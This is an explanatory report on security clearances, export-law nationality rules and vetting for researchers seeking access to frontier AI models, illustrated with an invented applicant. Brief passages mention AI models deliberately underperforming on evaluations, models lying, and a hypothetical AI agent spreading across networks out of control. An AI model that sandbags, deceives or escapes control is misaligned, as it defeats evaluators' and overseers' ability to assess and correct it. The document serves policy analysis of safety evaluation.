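# Security clearance and nationality screening of researchers who seek access to frontier AI models

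## Who needs access to frontier models, and what a security screen checks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build the leading ones mostly keep the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model, on their own servers. Safety researchers test these models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, study how they work inside, or try to make them safer. Outsiders who want to do this work need the company's permission for anything beyond the public product, and employees need permission for the most sensitive parts. That permission increasingly depends on passing a screen, which is a check on the person seeking access.

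Researchers don't need to pass a screen to use open-weight models, because developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, some of these models are approaching frontier systems in tests of hacking ability, though closed models still lead on the hardest tasks in exploiting software flaws. A researcher who fails a screen can therefore still do much safety research, but not on the models that worry governments most.

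### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further. White-box access gives a full view of the internals. The scheme is based on published literature and expert discussion, not on a trial comparing what evaluators found at different levels of access.

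Researchers can use an ordinary public account to study the product as the public uses it, including how easily a user can talk the model out of a refusal (a "jailbreak"). But a public account is a poor way to measure what the model can do. When the model fails a test, it may be unable to do the task, or refusals and filters may have blocked it. Query limits can also leave too few results for reliable statistics, and a public account only gives access to models that are already on sale.

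Pre-deployment access lets evaluators test a model before release, when a bad result can still change the company's decision. They may also see the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which helps them tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it, refusing, or deliberately underperforming. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A security screen that outlasts the testing period excludes even researchers who would have passed it.

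To test the worst case, evaluators need a model with reduced safeguards. A company can give them a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests, or switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Evaluators can then estimate how much the model could help someone planning a biological attack, and compare the results with the filters on and off to see how much protection they add.

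Fine-tuning, or further training on the researcher's own examples, can reveal harmful skills that prompting misses. If a short round of it brings out such a skill, the model already had it, and a thief with the weights could bring it out too. Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each next word fragment. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. By sampling alone, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, since (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ falls to 0.05 near n = 30,000. With log-probabilities, she can calculate the answer's probability in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of its successive fragments. This works for answers with fixed wording, but she still has to sample for an idea with a thousand possible phrasings.

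White-box access lets a researcher see a model's activations, which are the numbers that pass through it as it processes text, and its gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would shift its output. She can train a simple detector on the activations to find out whether the model represents its own statement as a lie. She can also alter the activations directly to see whether the model shows a dangerous behaviour that no prompt had produced.

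Each deeper level of access carries more risk for the company. Log-probabilities can let an outsider work out the dimensions of a model's architecture, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the weights. But unlike an employee who can copy the weights, a researcher can read activations through a monitored interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues list personnel screening as a safeguard alongside temporary accounts, audit trails, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. How much a company needs to know about a person depends partly on how many of these other safeguards it has in place.

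### Who asks for access

Company staff have the deepest access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export law and AI laboratories, singles out employees who run evaluations or handle unreleased models, weights or source code. Companies may do little to limit access internally. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports, citing people familiar with the firm, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects.

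Government institutes also need access, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU's AI Office has a published legal power to evaluate models and bring in independent experts, while the United States relies on companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to offer the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI's chief executive has said that the company submitted its Astra model, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The testing framework is confidential. The threshold for which models the order covers is classified, according to RUSI, so an outside researcher without a clearance cannot check it.

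Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models under agreements with the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many contributors include staff of both organisations, says that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that give more access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms few outsiders see. Demand for this work should grow if companies honour the voluntary accord that six of them signed at the White House in September 2026, which includes third-party evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

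Academics and independent researchers can often use only the public interface unless a company admits them to a special programme. Computer security researchers have more of these programmes open to them than most, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, because companies want defenders to find software flaws before attackers do. Some of these researchers told RUSI or said publicly that they could not tell what kind of access they had received.

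Some organizations broker access for others. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where no single auditor has all the expertise. A university group might then get access to a model under an evaluator's contract. Someone has to decide whether the company screens each member of the group or the broker vouches for them.

### Four things to ask about a person

A screener can ask about an applicant's citizenship, conduct and finances, affiliations and contacts, and physical location. The answer to one of these questions may not indicate the answer to another. For example, Lin Yue, an invented applicant, grew up in China, became a US permanent resident last year and works at a university in Boston. She is spending this term in Singapore and has applied for white-box access to an unreleased model.

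Because the researcher is a permanent resident, US export law treats her like a citizen, and a company could show her controlled technology in Boston without a licence. But US agencies grant security clearances only to citizens, with narrow exceptions. Her conduct and finances raise no concern, since she has no convictions or debts and her former employers speak well of her. A careful reviewer would want to know more about her contacts, because she still writes papers with her old supervisor, whose institute takes money from the Chinese military. Her location is also a problem until she returns home, because sending controlled technology to Singapore is an export regardless of the recipient's citizenship.

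Two years earlier, when she held a work visa, export law would have treated her as a foreign person, and the company might have needed a licence to give her access, even if her bank balance and co-authors were the same. The company would never have needed one for an American-born colleague who wrote the same papers with the same supervisor.

A similar criminal case is pending. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against an OpenAI engineer who is a Saudi citizen. He is also a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so export law's nationality test would not have kept him out. Prosecutors also allege that he frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in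 office*, and a review of contacts looks for such ties. No court has tested the allegations, and nobody knows whether a review when he was hired would have found anything.

### US persons, foreign persons and the three kinds of check

Two sets of US rules matter here. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

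Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that protected individuals include refugees and people with asylum. The US Department of State (2024) draws the same line in ITAR, which counts permanent residents and protected individuals as US persons and relies on the immigration statute's inclusion of citizens among the protected. Everyone else is a foreign person, however long they have lived in the US. This includes people on study and work visas, as the University of Washington's *Foreign Person* explains to its staff.

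The definitions also cover organisations. A foreign government agency is a foreign person, so UK AISI is one regardless of how many Americans it employs. For certain listed sections of the EAR, "U.S. person" also includes anyone who is physically in the United States. A Brazilian student in California can therefore be a US person under a section that restricts what US persons may do, and still be a foreign person when a company considers showing her controlled technology. The foreign-person definition is the one that applies to access. Releasing controlled technology or source code to her is a "deemed export", which the EAR treats as an export to Brazil even though nothing leaves California.

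A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information. US adjudicators consider factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. A clearance does not require a private company to give the holder access to its model, and a researcher who tests an unclassified model may never need one.

Vetting is the wider practice of checking someone's identity, background, finances and contacts. Governments do it, and so do employers, sometimes under a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. Vetting can be as simple as checking a passport and a sanctions list, or nearly as thorough as a clearance investigation.

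A nationality screen admits or excludes people by citizenship or immigration status, regardless of their conduct. The Commerce Department imposed one in June 2026 by requiring a licence for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models. Such a rule is quick to apply to employees whose citizenship and immigration records are on file, but much harder to apply to anonymous users of a public product.

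### Why governments and companies screen, and why critics object

The first security reason to screen researchers is the risk of theft. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Methods, plans and the names of partners are also worth stealing, and a person can memorise them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that companies have begun to recruit from US intelligence for the same purpose. A separate risk is that an evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it for a cyberattack, or leak ways to defeat the filters. An insider could also sabotage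 a model by tampering with it or disabling its safeguards.

Critics mostly accept these dangers but dispute the remedy. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have when they are denied access. It also warns that users in allied countries can suddenly lose access to a model. Just Security argues that treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk would drive researchers to competitors abroad, and would prefer that laboratories judge people by their contacts and conduct. Excluding researchers can also reduce safety, because evaluators with too little access can miss a dangerous capability. A screen can therefore make a model harder to steal but leave its dangers less well understood, and its overall effect depends on how many spies it stops and how many useful researchers it keeps out.

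| Screen | Who runs it | What it controls | Main things checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | A government | Classified information, including classified tests and thresholds | Citizenship, conduct, finances, foreign ties |
| Export-law nationality test | BIS or the State Department sets the rule; the company or university applies it | Controlled technology, source code and technical data | Citizenship or immigration status; location |
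| Trusted-access programme | An AI company | Models or settings withheld from the public | Identity, employer, intended use |
| Employee vetting | An AI company or other employer | Unreleased models, weights and source code | Background, finances, contacts |
| Visitor vetting | A US national laboratory | Its sites, computers and projects | Citizenship, affiliations, contacts |

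## How a security clearance is granted, and whom it leaves out

Researchers can't apply for a US security clearance themselves. Under Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), which sets the basic rules, agencies may seek a clearance only for someone who has a foreseeable need for classified information and who works for the government or acts for it, for example as a contractor, consultant or grant-holder. An independent safety researcher who wants to read a classified test result therefore can't start the clearance process.

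Suppose that Lin Yue, the invented researcher in Boston who had a green card, has since become a US citizen. A contractor that tests AI models for a US agency wants to hire her for a post that requires a Top Secret clearance, the level above Secret.

### From sponsorship to investigation

Before a researcher can be cleared, her employer needs its own clearance. According to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a company can't nominate itself, so an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that a specific contract requires access to classified information. The company then has 20 days to submit its ownership chart, a certificate of its foreign interests and a list of its key managers, among other documents. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines these for foreign ownership, control or influence, and also looks at parent companies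 and private equity backers. A small evaluation organisation with money from abroad would probably have to explain that funding.

Lin then fills in a long questionnaire about her life, including her jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel. Most people in her position still use Standard Form 86. The government has begun to replace its three old forms with a single one. It collected only about 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform. Investigators send back 2.9 per cent of submissions because of missing fingerprints and similar faults, and each takes an average of 12.5 days to fix.

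An applicant must also consent to investigators obtaining her bank records, credit reports and travel records for as long as she has access and for three years afterwards. The 1995 order lets them use this consent only on certain grounds, such as unexplained wealth or credible evidence of a leak.

The depth of the investigation depends on the post. The government is moving from five tiers of investigation to three, for low, moderate and high risk. Secret clearances fall in the moderate tier and Top Secret clearances in the high tier. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former intelligence official explains that investigators may look into finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use, and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and family. The CIA also gives a polygraph test.

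Some people start work before their vetting is finished, because an agency can make a preliminary determination from partial checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers don't have to wait for the final decision. The data are incomplete, with only about half of agencies responding in one recent quarter. The estimate also covers all kinds of federal vetting, so it doesn't show how many Top Secret applicants see classified information early. Temporary access to classified information is a separate step, which the 1995 order reserves for exceptional circumstances.

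### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators, who are trained officials at an agency, decide the case. Since June 2017 all agencies have used the same criteria, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The thirteen guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference (A to C);
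- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and finances (D to F);
- alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions (G to I);
- criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology (J to M).

Each guideline lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and facts that may mitigate the concern. Adjudicators weigh the "whole person" instead of using a points system. They consider how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, why she did it, whether someone could use it to pressure her, and whether it is likely to happen again. One unresolved concern can be enough for a denial. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant can be denied even though nobody has shown that she did anything wrong. If an agency thinks it can manage a particular risk, it can approve her with conditions.

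Lying about a problem often hurts an application more than the problem itself. Refusing to answer truthfully normally leads to denial under the personal conduct guideline. The trade publication ClearanceJobs found that drug-related denials in 2025 usually involved people who had failed to disclose their drug use or said they intended to continue because their state allowed it. That matters for AI researchers in California, where cannabis is legal under state law but not federal law.

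### Foreign influence and foreign preference

Guideline B, foreign influence, deals with what other people might get the applicant to do. It covers Lin's parents in China and the former supervisor with military funding. Contact with a foreign relative or colleague is a concern if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, manipulation, pressure or coercion. Adjudicators consider the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for sensitive information, so a weekly call to a mother in Chengdu is a greater concern than one to a mother in Ottawa. They also consider substantial property or business interests abroad, and anyone who shares the applicant's home, regardless of citizenship, if the relationship creates a heightened risk.

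Lin can respond by showing that her contacts' positions and activities make it unlikely that she will have to choose between them and the United States. This might work for her parents if they are retired schoolteachers, but it is much harder to argue for the supervisor. Or she can show that her ties to the United States are so deep and longstanding that she would resolve any conflict in its favour, though a person who naturalised last year has had less time to form such ties than one who came as a child. The guideline also excuses casual and infrequent contact, but few people could describe their relationship with their parents that way.

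Applicants with relatives in a troubled country can still be approved. The Department of Defense (2017) opened a case over one applicant's ties to Afghanistan, and the applicant answered the government's statement of reasons, asked for a hearing and won. The case concerned sensitive rather than classified information, and it doesn't show how often such applicants succeed.

Guideline C, foreign preference, covers what the applicant herself has done for another country. Holding dual citizenship or using the rights that come with it does not by itself disqualify her, unless it conflicts with US interests or she tries to conceal it. The earlier 2005 guidelines counted the exercise of foreign citizenship against an applicant, and ClearanceJobs (2017) described the change as the only major one from eight years of review.

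An applicant still raises a concern if she acquires another citizenship, fails to report a foreign passport when required, enters or leaves the United States without using her US passport, or works for a foreign government or army. It helps if she has the second citizenship only through birth or her parents, if she used it before she became American, or if she is willing to give it up. Lin would probably have little trouble here, because Chinese law withdraws citizenship from nationals who settle abroad and acquire another. A French-born colleague could keep both passports but would have to be open about them.

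The directive forbids discrimination by national origin, but Guideline B is bound to fall hardest on first-generation immigrants, who are the most likely to have parents and former colleagues abroad. Many of the AI researchers a US agency might want come from China. The security argument for the guideline is that a hostile government can threaten relatives within its reach, however loyal the applicant is. Opponents can object that it counts against applicants for where their relatives live, which they can't control.

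### Non-citizens and nuclear secrets

The citizens-only rule comes from the 1995 order, which also allows an exception. Where there are compelling reasons, an agency may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a specific project. Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of her life, and she can't see anything more sensitive than the US government would release to her country of citizenship. A British researcher could therefore see more than a Chinese one, even if both had lived in Boston for a decade with green cards. The agency head or a designated senior official can make exceptions to these conditions.

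According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, Limited Access Authorizations are rare, and in practice, to grant one, the government must generally show that nobody with a clearance is available.

Most permanent residents, then, must become citizens before they can get a clearance, and naturalisation has slowed. The Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026), citing the Washington Post, compares approvals in the first eight months of 2026 with those in the same period of 2025. The backlog has passed 800,000 applications. Denials have fallen too, so the agency seems to be deciding fewer cases rather than rejecting more people. A permanent resident normally has to wait five years before naturalising. With a further 13-month wait for citizenship and about eight months for a contractor's Top Secret clearance,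 Lin would start classified work nearly seven years after she got her green card.

The Department of Energy has its own clearances because it protects nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act calls Restricted Data. A Q clearance requires roughly the same investigation as Top Secret and gives access to the most sensitive of this information. An L clearance is closer to Secret and covers less sensitive material. The department has adopted Directive 4 for both classified matter and special nuclear material, so Lin's parents and supervisor would raise the same questions there.

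### After the decision

If Lin succeeds, she must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and she still sees only what she needs for her work. Her agency then enrols her in continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that alerts security staff to events such as an arrest. This system has replaced reinvestigations every few years, and DCSA withdrew nearly all of its routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. ClearanceJobs reported that employers at a meeting between DCSA and industry told officials that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared worker from moving to a new contract, and that employers have no reliable timetable for a resolution.

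If she is denied a clearance, the 1995 order entitles her to a written explanation, as detailed as security allows. She can ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer at her own expense, reply in writing and appear in person. She can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) gives contractors a separate route, in which an administrative judge can hold a hearing, as happened in the Afghanistan case. But an agency head can withhold any of the order's procedures by certifying that the procedure would reveal classified information, and nobody can challenge the certificate.

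Courts rarely examine the merits of a denial. The leading case is Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a Trident submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not review the refusal itself. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the executive branch should judge whether a person might give away secrets, a prediction that outsiders are badly placed to review.

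Egan concerned an administrative board, but federal courts have since applied its reasoning to themselves. They usually dismiss a discrimination claim if they would have to re-examine the agency's reasons for denying a clearance. Constitutional claims have a somewhat better chance, because in Webster v. Doe, a few months after Egan, the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to pursue such claims. If Lin believed an adjudicator had really turned her down because she was born in China, she could raise it within the agency but would struggle to get a judge to look into it.

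### How long it takes, and how many people fail

Official 2026 figures for how long a clearance takes vary widely because some cover the whole process and others only the investigation. Until this year, the government also left out the slowest tenth of cases.

| What the figure covers | Period | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, national security posts, fastest 90% of cases | January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Performance Accountability Council |
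| Investigation only, all cases | April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole process, defence contractors, all cases | Mid-2026 | 197 days | 243 days | ClearanceJobs, from DCSA |

The last row applies to an outside researcher who joins a contractor. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days: 20 for the paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudication. Hiring more investigators would not shorten the adjudication, which is the longest stage.

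Clearance times have probably improved since last year. In early 2025, the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114, according to figures from Congress's audit office, GAO, cited by Homeland Security News Wire. GAO found that these times had lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The nearest comparable figure in the table is 148 days, and the government's new target is 75. But GAO has warned that the official data on timeliness are not reliable enough for proper oversight, so small changes from one quarter to the next may mean little.

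The backlog at DCSA fell from about 259,000 cases in September 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026, then rose to 121,000 by June. The Performance Accountability Council's supplement gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter, and neither document explains the difference. Both attribute the rise partly to continuous-vetting alerts that investigators have to follow up.

No one publishes an overall denial rate for security clearances. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* reports that the Defense Department's adjudication office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22 per cent. Those cases include routine checks for building passes and ordinary employment, so the rate for clearance applications alone is probably higher. Six years earlier, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had reported rates of 8.5 per cent and 0.0 per cent, respectively.

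Even a reliable rate would leave out most of the people the system excludes. Non-citizens and people without a sponsor mostly never apply, and others give up or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have gone elsewhere rather than go through the vetting, though it gives no number.

### The British system

Britain screens in layers. Almost everyone who works for the government passes the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a pre-employment check on identity, right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions. Officials don't regard it as a clearance. The main clearances above it are:

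- the Counter-Terrorist Check, for people who work near public figures or at certain sensitive sites, or who handle information useful to terrorists;
- the Security Check, for regular access to secret material, which adds a look at the person's finances;
- Developed Vetting, for regular access to top secret material, which adds a long personal interview and enquiries among people who know the applicant.

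In the UK, as in the United States, an employer has to sponsor the applicant. The main difference is that the UK does not generally require citizenship, although the government reserves some sensitive posts for UK nationals. Departments usually expect applicants to have lived in the UK for three years for the Counter-Terrorist Check, five for the Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, because vetting officers need a history they can verify, but departments can accept shorter periods.

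The two systems can therefore treat the same person in opposite ways. An Indian citizen who has worked in London for six years may well pass the British Security Check, but one who has worked in San Francisco for six years can't normally get any American clearance. A British citizen who has just returned from six years in San Francisco may have difficulty meeting the British residence rule.

A person who loses a clearance can appeal within the department and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body that advises the department. But the panel doesn't hear appeals from job applicants, so a researcher rejected at that stage has less recourse than an American applicant has under the 1995 order.

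### Where safety researchers meet these rules

UK AISI has tried to keep its recruitment fairly open. In its 2025 job notices, it required the baseline check, strongly preferred people who could get a Counter-Terrorist Check, and said that it would state in the notice if a post needed a higher clearance. It also encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, which favour British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens. This lets the institute recruit Americans, among others. Recent arrivals may still be unable to do some of the work until they have lived in Britain for long enough.

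The institute's grants are open to more people than its jobs. The Alignment Project, an AI safety research fund that UK AISI launched in 2025, took applications from researchers abroad. A mathematician at a foreign university can use the fund's money to prove theorems without needing access to British secrets.

At CAISI, citizenship matters at the hiring stage, before any clearance. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, and ordinary federal civil service posts are open only to US citizens and nationals, with limited exceptions. A permanent resident can therefore be ineligible for a job testing models there even if the job involves nothing classified. Directive 4 can also apply to unclassified work, because it covers "sensitive" positions, whose holders could seriously damage national security through the nature of their work.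 It extends to consultants and grant-holders as well as employees.

Whether a researcher needs a clearance depends on the information a test involves, regardless of how powerful the model is. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because an evaluator has to know the right answer to judge the model's, and the right answer is often Restricted Data. In 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency tested an Anthropic model for this kind of knowledge in a Top Secret setting. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, so an uncleared researcher who got a design out of a model could have a legal problem. Tests that draw on secret intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programmes also require a clearance, as does any work on classified networks.

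Most other safety research doesn't require a clearance. Researchers can study jailbreaks, hidden goals, deception and the inner workings of a model without classified information, and much testing for biological and hacking risks uses unclassified material. Some people without a clearance can run a test but can't learn how the government will use it, for instance because the threshold in the June 2026 executive order is classified.

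The wait is most serious in an emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) examines how the US government would bring in outside experts if, for example, someone stole a frontier model's weights or an AI agent spread across networks out of control. It draws on an analysis of federal hiring law and interviews with people in government, companies, universities and non-profits. It concludes that most of the necessary expertise is outside government, and that the government would need it within days or weeks in a crisis. Even the faster ways of hiring routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months more, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material (TS/SCI) takes from six months to over a year. The citizenship rule excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in the United States, and the standards on drug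 use may put off others, especially in Silicon Valley.

Clearances are only one of the obstacles they found. Under one hiring scheme, the government and an expert's employer share the cost of her pay, but the scheme excludes for-profit companies, where many of the best-qualified people work. Another lets agencies hire consultants, but not for work that regular staff already do. Researchers with shares in an AI company face conflict-of-interest rules that could require them to sell, even for a few weeks' service. These findings come from legal analysis, interviews and hypothetical crises, so they are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how many experts each one would stop.

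The institute recommends more interim clearances, shorter look-back periods for past drug use, and a national reserve corps of experts whom the government has vetted in advance and trains regularly. The reserve corps seems the most useful, because the months of vetting would be over before the experts were needed. But the corps would consist only of American citizens unless agencies also made much more use of limited access for non-citizens or gave the corps unclassified work.

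## How export law makes nationality a condition of access

A researcher who never handles classified information may still need a US government licence to do her job, because showing her controlled technology can count as a deemed export. The company must determine for itself whether the deemed-export rule applies, and it breaks the law if it gets this wrong.

### The deemed-export rule in six steps

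A company can stop at the first answer that rules out a licence.

1. Does BIS control the item? BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that need a licence for some destinations. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* define "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Technology that isn't on the list gets the catch-all label EAR99 and usually needs no licence.
2. Is the company releasing it? Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), letting someone look at an item that reveals the technology is enough, and so is describing it in conversation or in writing. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the version that only a machine runs.
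3. Is the recipient a foreign person? Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not, so for them the company can stop here.
4. Which country counts? The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. BIS gives the example of a Chinese citizen who later became a Canadian citizen, and whom it treats as Canadian. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.
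5. Would the company need a licence to send the same item to that country? If not, it doesn't need one to show the item to the person.
6. Does an exception apply? Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, according to Just Security.

Affiliation can matter as well as nationality. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra restrictions. If an Indian researcher is on sabbatical from one of them, a US company needs a licence to show him even technology that it could freely send to India, because BIS treats showing it to him as releasing it to his employer. If he has resigned, BIS treats him like any other Indian citizen. Apart from a current employer, a person's contacts and conduct usually become relevant only once the company has to apply for a licence.

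### Applying for a licence

Each application covers one person, so a company with 30 foreign researchers on a controlled project may have to file 30 applications. With each one, the company sends BIS its technology control plan and copies of the researcher's passport, visa and work authorisation. It must also include a letter explaining what the researcher will do with the technology, and where. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is too vague.

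The company also submits a résumé with her place of birth, other citizenships, education, jobs, publications and military service, and must explain any gaps. BIS uses the résumé to judge whether the technology might reach someone unauthorised. The company can mention her family or property in the United States, or skills that few others have. The review therefore covers her personal history as well as her nationality, but involves far less investigation than a security clearance.

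BIS's stated policy is to approve a licence application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The researcher must promise in writing to get any authorisation the rules require before passing the technology on. The company must report every year on her job and immigration status, and the licence is valid only while her visa and work authorisation are valid. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs the licence. If she moves to another company, BIS ends her old employer's reporting duty, and her new employer would have to apply for its own licence.

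The company must keep her away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that BIS processed licence applications more slowly on average in that period, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The law firm gives no average wait for individual researchers, but even a two-week wait could be longer than some outside evaluators get with a model before its release.

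### Stricter rules for weapons technology

Under the State Department's ITAR, by contrast, a release is an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residence, according to Boston College's guidance for its staff. The Chinese-born Canadian in BIS's example is therefore both Chinese and Canadian under ITAR, even if she has given up her Chinese citizenship.

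According to Just Security, the State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. A Chinese researcher on a work visa is therefore very unlikely to get the licence they need.

An AI company can't always tell in advance which rules will apply to a test. A question about explosives might produce an answer from a chemistry textbook, information that the EAR control, or technical data about a weapon. According to Just Security, companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, including certain chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations, but could still let them use the model for other work. This exclusion would be much narrower than a ban on access, but it would affect some of the tests for the most serious dangers.

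### Published and fundamental research

Export law does not restrict most academic research. The EAR generally excludes published technology and fundamental research, which BIS defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. The EAR should therefore not restrict a university group that studies an open-weight model and publishes all its results, whatever its members' nationalities.

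The exclusion is harder to apply to a closed model, because it covers technology that arises from the research but not controlled technology that a company provides so that the research can begin. If a company gives a university group controlled source code, the code stays controlled even if the group plans to publish its findings.

The exclusion also doesn't apply when researchers accept limits on publication. Companies often require outside evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements, which may forbid them to publish some results. According to BIS's guidelines, people who may need licences include foreign students in collaborative research with publication restrictions. Restrictions alone don't make a licence necessary, because the company must still determine whether BIS controls the information. A new method for making a nerve agent might be on a control list, for example, while a finding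 that a model flatters its users probably isn't.

This means that publishing everything can be both the legally simplest and the most dangerous course for safety researchers. If a team discovers how to make a model give useful advice on growing a pathogen, most people would want it to withhold the details. But if the team agreed with the company to do so, it would have accepted a restriction of the kind that can end the exclusion.

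### Source code, weights and outputs

A foreign researcher might read a model's source code, copy its weights, see its answers or use it remotely. Export law treats these kinds of access differently. It applies most clearly to source code, which is explicitly listed in the deemed-export rule, but the company still has to find out whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls that particular code.

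Model weights are information, but it isn't obvious that anyone could learn from a file of billions of numbers how to develop or produce something. BIS addressed this in January 2025 by adding a category for the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a licence to export these weights to any country. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS would have presumed approval for Britain and 17 other partners, and denial for most other destinations.

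The rule excluded published weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful open one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open developers caught up. BIS thought that no existing model met the criteria at the time. The rule also exempted permanent regular employees from deemed-export licensing, which would have been little help to a visiting academic or an outside evaluator.

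No company ever had to comply with the rule in practice. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it in a new rule on AI chips. The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes BIS as saying the old rule "has never been enforced". The rescission removed the only category written specifically for model weights, but BIS can still try to restrict an individual company's model by letter, as it did in June 2026.

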